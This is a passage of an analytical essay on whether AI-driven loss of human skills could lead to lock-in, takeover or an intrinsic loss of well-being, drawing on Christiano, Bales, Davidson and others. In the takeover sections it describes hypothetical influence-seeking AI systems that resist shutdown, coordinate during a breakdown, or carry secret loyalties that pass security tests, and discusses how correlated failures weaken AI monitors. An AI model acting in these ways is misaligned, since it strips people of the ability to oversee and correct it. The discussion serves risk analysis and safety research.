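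Some remedies work even when the overseer is tired. An employer can plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. This would be especially useful because a falling catch rate among rested reviewers would be direct evidence that L3 was coming true. The employer can also move reviewers between tasks, or have them regularly do the underlying job without AI, so that someone in the organization always understands the work well enough to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

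### The companies that use AI most

If people are losing the skill to correct AI, early signs should appear at the companies that build it. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026).

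These figures are compatible because they count different things. Anthropic's measures who wrote the code, and DeepMind's measures whether a person took part. If an engineer tells an AI what to build and the AI writes every line, the change counts toward both. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of new code across Google as a whole, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it.

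To assess L3, we would need to know how many serious faults the staff could find and repair if they couldn't trust the AI. Neither figure measures this, but the amount of code is a reason for concern. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In the third quarter they shipped over 45 times as much, according to the later filing. An engineer who could read all her new code in two hours a day in 2024 would need 16 hours at eight times the volume and 90 hours at 45 times. She would have to read selectively or let AI do some of the reading. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) calls reviewing the next bottleneck.

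People still do much of the difficult work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development. But the balance is shifting toward AI. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

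L3 is therefore probably false at these companies today. But most of their engineers learned to program before AI could do it for them, just as the first operators of the automated plants Bainbridge described had learned to control them by hand. A better test will come when most reviewers have never built anything large without AI.

### Checking the work and relying on experts

People can often check an answer they could never have found. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a door, and a short computer program can check a formal proof that took years to discover. If correcting AI required only checks like these, people could lose most of their skills and still remain in control.

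Such checks are easy because the standard is clear and the result comes at once. A diner can tell that her soup is too salty, but not that it will make her ill tomorrow. In the benefits office, the agency checked against a standard every year, but it had chosen the wrong one. The ease of checking is a strong objection to L2 where AI leaves people hungry, cold or frightened, since they will notice that without any training. The objection is weaker where the harm builds up slowly or changes what people want. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make ever more addictive content. People who have come to love that content are unlikely to report that anything is wrong.

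Societies have also relied on experts for thousands of years. Few members of parliament could design a bridge, but parliaments can still replace a bad policy on bridges by checking experts' track records, asking for second opinions and listening to rivals criticize each other. L3 therefore has to mean that nearly all the experts are gone, not just that ordinary people know very little. That is a strong assumption, and a country could keep it from coming true fairly cheaply by paying a few people in each important field to stay in practice. They could notice and diagnose problems, though there would be too few of them to take over the work.

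If AI replaced the experts too, second opinions could lose much of their value, because AI advisers can make the same mistakes. Two copies of the same model will mostly miss the same faults. Models from different companies should do better, but they may still miss some of the same faults because they have learned from much of the same text.

### Could AI advisers make up for lost skills?

L4 would be false if people had AI advisers they could rightly trust. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks such advisers would help a lot. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he proposes that governments require AI developers to give other firms deep enough access to their models to adapt and align them. People could then choose an adviser from a firm they trusted, and developers would not have to release their models to everyone.

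Greenblatt had earlier debated Kulveit's team in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers could cheaply align an AI system with one person's intentions. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, he argued, so they would ask their AI systems whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. They would not need to agree on a plan, because each would be acting in their own interest. He conceded that this argument was not conclusive. He was more worried that a few humans would use AI to seize power, or that AI systems would be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

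One of the paper's authors granted that this kind of alignment might be enough, but mainly wanted to know how much people would have to give up to coordinate instead of racing each other. If they had to give up a lot, they might walk into the trap even though they understood it.

Another reply was that companies and governments, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and an AI system aligned to an institution will serve that institution. Even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. An AI adviser supervised by the government might tell a citizen that she was losing influence and that only a massive reform of government would help, but then decline to help her bring it about.

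The two sides also disagreed about competition. In one example, two rival teams each have their own AI. The people in team A ask their AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week. Those in team B ask for the same, on the condition that they stay in charge. One author predicted that team A would survive but that its people would no longer be in power. Greenblatt replied that team B's AI could pursue power exactly as team A's did and still let people decide what to do with the resources in the long run. The condition would then put team B at almost no disadvantage, provided that alignment was solved.

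In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors gave another example. Monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a human city, and some of them have honest human advocates. Other humans care only about their own growth and earn more because they don't spend time on monkeys. The advocates see what is happening but become a small, weak minority. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and paying rent ruins them. The author was not certain this would happen, and thought it depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

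These replies are mostly about power. The monkeys' advocates understand the problem and tell the truth about it. If people had such advisers, L4 would be false and the lock-in argument would fail, even if gradual disempowerment still happened. Greenblatt's case is therefore stronger against the lock-in argument than against the one it was aimed at.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a problem that does concern competence. An AI system that faithfully follows a person's wishes won't necessarily make her wiser. If she would rather not question a cherished belief, the system won't challenge it, and she may never notice that the belief is wrong.

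People also need good reason to trust their adviser, which is hard to get once they have lost their skills. In the benefits office, the ten assessors could test an AI adviser on 400 cases they had already decided. A country without assessors would have to rely on the adviser's reputation or on other AI systems' assessments of it. It would be much safer to test advisers while there are still people who know the right answers. But developers keep replacing their models, so somebody would have to keep repeating the tests.

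### How long could a fault last?

After a breakdown, people may have only days to take over. In the lock-in argument, the services keep running, so people usually have years to relearn what they have forgotten, and the AI may be able to teach them. Suppose the country with the faulty benefits office has no assessors left and needs two years to train some. The AI wrongly refuses another 60,000 people in that time, which is a terrible injustice, but one that ends once the new assessors can take over.

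A fault therefore becomes permanent only if something keeps people from ever relearning the skills to correct it, or makes relearning useless. The harm might become irreversible before they are ready, for example if an AI-run laboratory released a deadly virus. People might understand the fault but have lost the power to act, in which case disempowerment makes it last. Or they might never notice that anything is wrong, and so have no reason to relearn.

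A fault that affects only some countries is unlikely to go unnoticed forever. If a neighboring country has a different benefits system and far fewer people living on its streets, even people with no expertise can see the difference. They can also copy their neighbor's system, which takes much less skill than designing one. This protection disappears if every country uses the same few AI models to run its services in the same way.

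## Would weakened humans be easier to overpower?

Nobody has to want power in the lock-in argument. The AI in the benefits office refuses the wrong people because the agency gave it a bad goal, and it wouldn't fight anyone who came to correct it. In the takeover argument, people face an opponent. It has five premises:

- **T1:** Some AI systems or people would seize control if they could.
- **T2:** Capable and independent humans would have stopped or deterred them.
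- **T3:** Enfeeblement removes that check.
- **T4:** Nothing else, such as AI that defends people, replaces the check.
- **T5:** The takeover lasts.

T1 is clearly true of people, who have attempted coups in dozens of countries within living memory. It is disputed for AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales sketches the usual reasoning, which is that some AI systems will act to promote a goal, and many of these will seek money, technology and influence because they help with almost any goal. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, partly because of weaknesses in this reasoning and partly because people will probably act to reduce the risk.

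Even if T1 is true, enfeeblement matters only if T2 is also true. If the attacker would have beaten people at their strongest, their weakening makes no difference to the outcome.

### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes power over others from power to do things. One person has power over another if she can get him to do what he otherwise wouldn't. She has power to do things if she can carry out a broad range of actions, such as earning a living or raising a family. Someone who gains illegitimate power over other people does so at their expense. But when a researcher cures cancer, both she and her patients gain a great deal of power to do things.

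Losing skills makes people less able to do things, but it doesn't by itself give anyone power over them. The takeover argument depends on the further claim that somebody could exploit their weakness. If a town's residents have forgotten how to purify water, whoever runs the water plant can threaten to shut it down, and the residents can't run it themselves.

Bales describes several ways AI could disempower people. It might dominate them, by using illegitimate power to direct what they do. It might incapacitate them, by depriving them of what they need to build a decent life. Or it might disenfranchise humanity, so that people no longer have a say in where civilization goes, though they could still live comfortably.

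An AI system would have a reason to control people only if it could use their labor or if they could threaten it. Bales therefore thinks domination is most likely in a "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to control people but not so strong that people are useless and harmless to it. Such a zone may not exist, since any system able to control people might also be able to do without them.

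Enfeeblement would probably make domination less likely in one respect, because weak people are less useful and less threatening, but it would also remove some of AI's reasons to leave people alone. Bales points out that force is often a bad way to get what one wants. Even the winner of a war suffers losses, and people under attack would retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled, so an AI system might prefer to trade. These reasons to trade would last only as long as people had something to sell or could do serious damage to an attacker. An AI system that wanted the land under a city would have less reason to pay for it if the inhabitants could neither work nor defend their homes.

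An AI system would also need a reason to take a lot of land. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one stock trade in the next minute would gain little from controlling a city. Bales thinks the more drastic kinds of disempowerment are plausible mainly if some systems have goals so long-term and large-scale that more resources always help. It is an open question whether AI systems will develop such goals.

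### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how an AI takeover could happen without a single brilliant machine that surprises everyone. It starts during training, when developers search through huge numbers of possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because pleasing its developers is a good way to get influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

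At first, these systems gain influence by being useful. They make money for their owners and give politicians sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. People broadly understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is and precautions are expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would serve as that warning.

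Meanwhile, society hands over more and more work, until it could no longer recover if its automated systems failed together. Once people and institutions can no longer shut the systems down and carry on, the systems no longer have to stay on good terms with them and have more to gain from controlling what comes after a breakdown.

Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems go wrong, which makes the original shock worse and pushes other systems into situations unlike any they trained on. Frightened people also make mistakes. This resembles the collapse in the fragility argument, but afterwards people face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of.

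There might also be no visible breakdown. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that nothing happens. Any response would have to go through the same automated institutions, and by then it could be too late.

The turning point in this scenario depends more on how heavily a country relies on AI than on how skilled its people are. In the earlier food example, a country with a fallback capacity of 50% could manage for 70 days without AI, and one with 10% for only 14 days. Suppose that both countries have equally good engineers, who need 30 days to find and remove every system that has misbehaved. The first country can credibly threaten to switch its AI off, but the second would starve before the engineers had finished.

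Skill matters more for catching influence-seeking systems early. Christiano compares efforts to suppress such systems to an immune system, and argues that they work only while the defenders have some advantage in understanding. Once AI systems can outthink people, the defenses must be automated too, and the automated defenders may themselves start seeking influence. Human experts could help for a while, but they would eventually fall behind even if they kept all their skills.

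### Would AI systems gain from a breakdown?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned the turning point in the comments on *What failure looks like*. Ngo argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other and strengthen society's protections. For example, an AI system that manages half of a country's investments presumably has a stake in the stock exchange opening tomorrow. Ngo added that society might already be unable to recover if all the world's leaders launched coups at once, but that this is unlikely unless they can coordinate and hold each other to the plan.

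Wei Dai replied that such failures don't need much coordination. During China's warlord era, many military commanders became warlords at around the same time. Dai thinks leaders of rich democracies don't launch coups today because they can't see anything they could do afterward that would be better than using the power they already have. AI systems might see more to gain. They might expect to eventually lose their influence back to people unless they act, or they might be able to seize human property in the confusion. People might even give them more power, hoping they would end the emergency.

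The history partly supports Dai. After China's president Yuan Shikai died in 1916, the central government lost control of its generals, and each had good reason to keep his troops for himself whatever the others did. A breakdown of central authority could put AI systems in the same position. But the warlords spent years fighting each other, and by the end of 1928 the Nationalists had at least nominally reunited the country. If AI systems grabbed power separately, they might also obstruct each other, which would make T5 less likely. People living through such a conflict might not be much better off, as the warlords' wars were terrible for civilians.

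Ngo then narrowed the question to whether the systems that would benefit from a catastrophe could coordinate against those that would oppose it. Ngo thought this would be difficult if each system were about as powerful as a company is now, but fairly easy if each were as powerful as a country. It would also depend on how many of the powerful systems were mostly on people's side and on whether attacking was easier than defending. Ngo thought that systems seeking influence would probably be able to coordinate eventually, but was quite uncertain.

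A later commenter complained that Christiano's scenario is vague about whether AI must control armies before people are unable to recover, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. This matters for T3, because people would need different abilities in each case. Engineers who could run power stations by hand might be enough to defeat AI systems that had no army, but they would also need protection if the AI systems had one.

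Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, thought Christiano's wording had misled readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies. Christiano agreed that such armies were an important part of the scenario, but he expected people to lose before any army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a straightforward war against AI. For example, AI systems could wait for two countries to fight each other. On this view, unity and stability would give people more time but would not solve the problem.

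### When people seize power

The attackers could also be people, such as a president or the head of an AI company who uses AI to take over a country. A would-be dictator needs help from soldiers, police officers and clerks. The main check is that they can refuse, which has little to do with how skilled they are.

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, some lawmakers climbed over the fence, and the 190 who got in voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours in all. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

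The soldiers could obstruct the president because he needed them, and stalling took no rare ability. Kulveit and colleagues describe this dependence as one of the main ties between governments and the people they rule. If a government treats its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders. If all else fails, the population can revolt.

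This check often fails, and armies have carried out many successful coups. But AI could remove the check altogether. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials would appeal to rulers because officials they could control would not take bribes, build their own following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. AI could also help the police predict a protest and stop it before it grew large enough to matter.

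*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could let a very small group seize power without the thousands of willing helpers this used to take. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The leader of an AI project could secretly make military robots loyal to himself, and they would pass the army's security tests and later turn on the government. Or a few officials could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they were ready for a coup.

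None of this requires people to become less capable. Suppose that every soldier in a country can still shoot, navigate and repair a truck, but the army has dismissed them all and bought drones that obey the president. The soldiers have lost their influence over the president. They would make better rebels than people with no training, but to resist a coup they would have to fight the drones, when before they could have refused to take part.

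For takeover by people, then, T3 is true only in a modified form. The check disappears when AI takes over the jobs, even if everyone keeps practicing them as a hobby. But it would survive much skill loss if the law kept people in the posts that matter. For example, a guard who must turn a key before the drones can fly doesn't need to know how a drone works, though he does need to understand what he is being asked to allow.

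Human skill would matter for finding secret loyalties in AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to audit their systems for such loyalties, and an auditor who has to rely on another AI's opinion may be relying on one with the same loyalty. They also propose that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. These two measures would spread power among more people without making any of them more skilled.

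A coup by people could also turn into a takeover by AI. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust the AI, because few humans are left to watch it. If the AI has aims of its own, it may keep control of the country.

### When weakness would make the difference

This example, again with made-up numbers, rates attackers and defenders on one scale of strength from 0 to 100. Capable and independent people can resist an attacker with a strength of up to 40, but weakened people can resist only up to 25. Any stronger attacker takes over. Enfeeblement therefore affects the result only when the attacker's strength is above 25 but no higher than 40.

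Weakness then makes no difference against an attacker with a strength of 20, who loses either way, or one with a strength of 70, who wins either way. It matters only in between:

added chance of takeover = chance that the attacker's strength is between 25 and 40

If attackers' strength is spread evenly from 0 to 100, capable people lose 60% of the time and weakened people 75%, so enfeeblement raises the chance of losing by 15 percentage points. If every attacker's strength is above 60, enfeeblement doesn't change the chance of losing.

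| Attackers' strength, spread evenly | Takeover if people are capable | Takeover if people are weakened | Added by enfeeblement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0 to 50 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 0 to 100 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 60 to 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Real conflicts involve luck, so the limits would not be this sharp. Strength also isn't a single quantity, since a country may be good at defending its computers and bad at keeping its people fed. But enfeeblement should still matter most when the two sides would otherwise be closely matched.

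The calculation implies that the more certain someone is that a superhuman AI would defeat humans, the less she should worry that enfeeblement will make them too weak to resist it. If such an AI attacked, even capable people would lose, so T2 would be false and enfeeblement would not change the outcome.

She could still worry about weakness at an earlier stage, because Critch and Krueger argue that it makes people more likely to release a dangerous system. That argument depends on a different version of T2, in which capable people would have prevented the attacker from existing.

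Timing is another difficulty. Suppose AI's strength starts at zero and grows by 5 points a year. Capable people are then safe for eight years and weakened people for five. The three extra years could be very useful if researchers spent them learning how to make AI safe. But skills may not fade fast enough for people to lose those years. In the earlier example of a profession that no newcomer learns, only a fifth of the experts would have retired after eight years.

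Dependence on AI can grow much faster than skills fade, because a company can dismiss its planners and scrap its old equipment within a year. If AI improves quickly, people who come under attack are more likely to have kept most of their skills but lost the staff and equipment they would fall back on. Skill loss would matter more if AI spent decades at a level where people could only just resist it, but recent progress gives little reason to expect that.

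### Could AI defend people instead?

People may not have to defend themselves alone. In the comments on the 2019 post, Christiano's median expectation was that people would make AI systems follow their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano thought that even if they failed, they would typically be able to build AI that helped defend them against other AI, at least for a long time. Shulman expected one extreme or the other. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would immediately use it to make more trustworthy AI, but if they had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly everything.

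Whether defensive AI makes human weakness irrelevant depends on how people and the AI work together. Suppose a country's defensive AI has a strength of 50, and attackers' strength is again spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the AI does all the defending, the chance of takeover is 50% whether people are capable or not, and T4 is false. But if human and AI strengths add up, the country can resist attackers with a strength of up to 90 when its people are capable and up to 75 when they are weakened, so enfeeblement raises the chance of takeover from 10% to 25%. That is still an increase of 15 percentage points, but it now makes a takeover two and a half times as likely.

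Their strengths might add up if, for example, the AI is good at spotting intruders in a power company's computers but only the engineers can safely disconnect the plant. They probably wouldn't add up in a battle between drones. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a future in which automated systems manage drones because the fighting is too fast for people to understand.

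In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects AI to do most of the work of monitoring other AI. He imagines a world in which AI writes most code, runs factories and investment firms, and would fight any war, while very few humans understand the most important fields. He doesn't think this is bad in itself, since stories that end well also involve good AI keeping bad AI in check. But even those stories reach a point when all the AI systems acting together could take over, and people are safe only because the systems don't try. If that is right, T2 will become false for capable people too, and human strength can protect people only until then.

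Defensive AI might also fail at the same time as the systems it watches. AI developers increasingly rely on "defense in depth", or several protections used together so that some can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that its success depends on how correlated the failures are. If the same training flaw makes one model attack and another overlook the attack, the second model is little better than no monitor.

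Human experts could be valuable here even if they are worse than the AI, because they tend to make different mistakes. For example, if an AI monitor misses 10% of attacks, a team of human experts misses 40%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both. If the team loses its skill and just agrees with the monitor, 10% get through. With its skill intact, the team would have stopped 60% of the attacks that the monitor missed, provided it had time to look at them.

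### Would a takeover last?

Past dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, his generals turned on him, or a foreign army invaded. AI could weaken some of these limits, since an AI ruler wouldn't age and an army of loyal machines wouldn't mutiny. Foreign armies might still intervene if AI had taken over only some countries. Shulman imagined a world in which the United States and China fall to their own AI systems, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. In this example, both kinds of state survive side by side, so the takeover lasts but is incomplete.

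Bales describes an incomplete takeover on a much larger scale. People keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilization in which humans have no say. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have extremely destructive weapons that would survive a first attack, so conquering Earth isn't worth the risk.

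Nobody on Earth would have to be worse off than today, but humanity would have lost nearly all of the future it might have shaped. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether the AI systems' civilization is worth having. Humans might also need to stay skilled to keep Earth, since the weapons would be a poor deterrent if people needed the AI systems' help to maintain and launch them.

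## Is the loss of human abilities a catastrophe even if nothing else goes wrong?

Suppose AI never breaks down, pursues a bad goal or attacks anyone. It gives everyone a comfortable home, excellent medical care and plenty of company. A forty-year-old woman in this world has never cooked a meal, found her own way across a city or read anything longer than a page. She doesn't know where her water comes from, and she lets AI choose her clothes, holidays and friends. She is healthy and cheerful, and so is nearly everyone she knows.

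The intrinsic-loss argument is that something has still gone badly wrong in her world. It has four premises:

- **I1:** Using one's abilities, understanding the world and directing one's life are part of a good life, and not only means to it.
- **I2:** People lose a great deal of these goods, and nearly everyone loses them.
- **I3:** What people gain from AI does not make up for the loss.
- **I4:** The loss lasts for later generations.

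The first three would be enough for a very great harm. An existential catastrophe also requires I4, since it has to be permanent.

I1 covers both abilities and control over one's life, and a person can lose one without losing the other. Someone who can't cook can still decide what to have for dinner, while a trained chef in prison can't choose what he eats. The woman in the example has lost both, but many people might lose only one.

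### What theories of well-being imply

In philosophy, "well-being" means how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory and treats perfectionism as a version of the third. Perfectionism has its own row in this table because it supports I1 most strongly.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Is losing abilities bad in itself? |
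|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | More pleasure than pain | No. Abilities matter only if they bring pleasure or prevent pain. |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Only for people who want to have or use the abilities. |
| Objective list | Having certain goods, whether or not one wants them | Yes, if the list includes goods such as knowledge, achievement or autonomy. |
| Perfectionism | Developing and using characteristically human capacities | Yes. Using these capacities is what a good life consists of. |

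A hedonist has to reject I1. On Jeremy Bentham's simple version, only the length and intensity of pleasures and pains count, so the cheerful woman has an excellent life. Critics reply that an oyster that felt faint pleasure for long enough would then have a better life than any human. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are better in kind than others. On Mill's view, people who could no longer follow a play would lose some of the best pleasures. But it is doubtful whether his view is still hedonism, since something other than pleasantness seems to make those pleasures better.

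On a desire theory, the answer depends on what each person wants. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants if AI writes one for her, but someone who has never wanted to do anything difficult loses nothing. Russell seems to rely partly on desires when he tells 80,000 Hours that human beings "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled". That claim could become false if people's desires changed.

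Objective list theories support I1 most easily, but many people find them elitist because they imply that a happy person may be missing something she has no interest in. Some philosophers therefore defend a hybrid theory, on which achievement and knowledge are good for people only if they enjoy or want them. A hybrid theorist wouldn't say that the cheerful woman should learn the piano, but could still say that someone who plays and loves it has a better life than she does.

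### The experience machine and the value of difficulty

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as that of writing a great novel, and you won't know you are on it. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in, because people want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

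Hedonists can reply that this reaction is a useful habit. People usually get more pleasure from an activity if they care about it for its own sake, so a creature that was good at pursuing pleasure would also come to distrust the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the hedonist's best defense and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at Nozick's example.

The example also supports I1 less than it may seem to. Someone could refuse to plug in because she doesn't want to be deceived, and still see nothing wrong with the cheerful woman's life. The woman isn't on the machine, her friends are real, and she knows that AI makes her dinner.

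To get from the machine to I1, we need to know what else people on the machine lack. In the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that they lack a "rational connection to reality", which consists of knowledge and achievement, because they have false beliefs and never bring anything about. The cheerful woman has few false beliefs, but she understands and achieves little.

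Hurka illustrates the value of achievement with a simple model. Each goal a person achieves other than by luck is worth one unit, plus one unit for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose a man builds a cabin. He has to put up the walls and the roof, and each of these requires two smaller jobs, such as cutting the logs and laying the foundation. The four small jobs are worth 1 unit each, the walls and the roof 3 each, and the cabin 7, for a total of 17. If he asks AI for a cabin and gets one, he has achieved at most one goal, worth 1 unit. Seven separate requests would be worth only 7 units.

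Knowledge works the same way in this model. Someone who understands a principle that explains six other facts has 17 units if the facts are linked like the jobs on the cabin, while someone who has picked up seven unrelated facts has 7. A person who gets every answer from AI could therefore know many things and still understand little. Hurka says the numbers are artificial, but they show why one might think a life of successful requests to AI is missing something.

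The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives a different reason why difficulty is valuable. According to Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, an achievement is a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that leads to some product. The product can be worthless. Nobody benefits much from having a climber on top of Mount Everest, but climbing there is a great achievement, and arriving by helicopter isn't one. Bradford is a perfectionist, which means she thinks it is good for us to exercise the capacities that make us human. She thinks the will is one of these capacities, and doing difficult things requires us to use it.

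On Bradford's account, the same act can be an achievement for one person and not for another. Tying his shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm, because it is hard for him. This creates a problem, which Bradford doesn't discuss, for the intrinsic-loss argument. If people become weaker, more things become difficult for them, so boiling an egg could be an achievement for the cheerful woman. If enfeebled people kept trying things that were hard for them and learned to do them competently, they might achieve as much as we do.

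Hurka's model avoids this result because the value of an achievement depends on how many steps the task has and how they fit together, and cooking an egg takes few steps however clumsy the cook. But the model implies that a skilled engineer's ordinary day's work may be worth more than Jim's struggle with his shoes, which is hard to accept. Complexity and effort probably both matter, and if so, the worst effect of AI would be to stop people from trying.

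### What Russell, Krook and Danaher think people would lose

Russell told 80,000 Hours that nuclear war and climate change would be disasters and that a human race without purpose is "another disaster", though he doesn't say the three would be equally bad. He thinks people could lose their purpose because curiosity isn't natural. Children who grew up alone in the woods would have some survival skills, he says, but they wouldn't write poetry or try to learn physics, because those interests come from thousands of years of culture.

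A person can lose purpose without losing ability. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his time, lost a match 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, though he could still beat almost any human player. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, report that he saw no point in going on because he could no longer be at the top even if he became the best human player. Other professionals responded differently and got better by studying AI's moves.

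In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook imagines an AI that acts in everyone's best interests. Krook compares its rule to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of an adult who can't make sensible decisions. Once AI makes better choices than people about jobs, partners and politics, a person must either decide for herself and do worse, or follow the AI and give up control of her life. Krook calls giving up this control a loss "for which no reward can adequately compensate".

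But someone can follow good advice without giving up control. A patient who takes the pills her doctor recommends has still made a decision and can stop taking them. A person advised by an AI would lose her autonomy if the AI could overrule her, which is disempowerment, or if she could no longer form aims of her own, which is a kind of skill loss. The claim that nothing could make up for losing autonomy also seems too strong. People join navies and monasteries, where others decide when they get up and what they do all day, and some of them are right to do so. Krook's claim is more plausible for someone who has lost all say over her life and can never get it back.

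John Danaher welcomes part of what the others fear. In *Automation and Utopia is now available*, a summary of his 2019 book, he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hurry to make humans obsolete at it. But he also thinks that automating the rest of life would threaten human flourishing, because it undermines achievement and makes the world harder to understand. He considers two remedies, merging with machines to stay useful and spending our time in virtual worlds. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he prefers the second, partly because the first would make people too dependent on technology and keep them working.

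Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm have explained in more detail how AI can take away achievement even from people who keep their jobs. They assess an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how much it was due to the person rather than luck, how much effort or time she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. Automation tends to weaken the first three. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm no longer has to work anything out, and a mechanic who looks after the robots only supports the work, as a road crew supports a band. People who design and supervise the machines are the exception, but Danaher and Nyholm expect that only an elite few will have such jobs.

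In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) objects that this argument is ambiguous. It may mean only that some achievements will disappear, or that people will have fewer chances to achieve things overall. The intrinsic-loss argument needs the second claim. New technology has always ended some kinds of achievement, such as navigating an ocean by the stars, while making others possible.

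### Could people spend their lives playing games?

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought a life without necessary work could be ideal. In his 1978 dialogue *The Grasshopper*, he sides with the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. He defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts a rule against it because she wants to play golf.

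In Suits's utopia, machines provide whatever people want, so every obstacle is unnecessary and anything difficult becomes a game. One character could have a house by wishing for it, but he builds it himself because carpentry takes more skill. Suits concludes that people would spend their time playing games and that this is the best life there is.

Christopher Yorke, another philosopher, objects that we have no idea what these games would be. According to Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Yorke rules out games that injure people, games that require lying, and games such as chess that would become boring over an endless life. Danaher replies that boxing would be harmless if doctors could heal every injury, and that people could switch games whenever they got bored. He also expects people with plenty of food and shelter to find new things to compete for, such as status. These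 replies seem to show that people wouldn't run out of things to do.

However, Suits's players, unlike the cheerful woman, are carpenters and athletes who work hard at things they don't have to do. If their lives are good because they use their skills, then I1 is true, and Suits is disputing I2. His utopia gives us no reason to be content with a world where people have stopped playing anything difficult.

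In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom takes the idea further and describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, and people need a culture that teaches them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In deep redundancy, even self-improvement takes no effort. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles while she slept, and AI could edit her brain so that she woke up able to speak Finnish.

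People in that world would be redundant but not enfeebled. They could be stronger and more skilled than anyone alive today, despite having done little to become so. How the intrinsic-loss argument applies to them depends on whether the value is in having an ability, using it or working to acquire it. Bradford's emphasis on effort suggests that a skill acquired overnight would add less to a life than one that took years, unless the person then used it to do something hard.

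### Would people keep up their skills by choice?

Bradford points out that people already choose difficult hobbies, such as baking bread and brewing beer, even though they could easily buy better. If AI freed them from work, they might do more of this, in which case I2 would be false.

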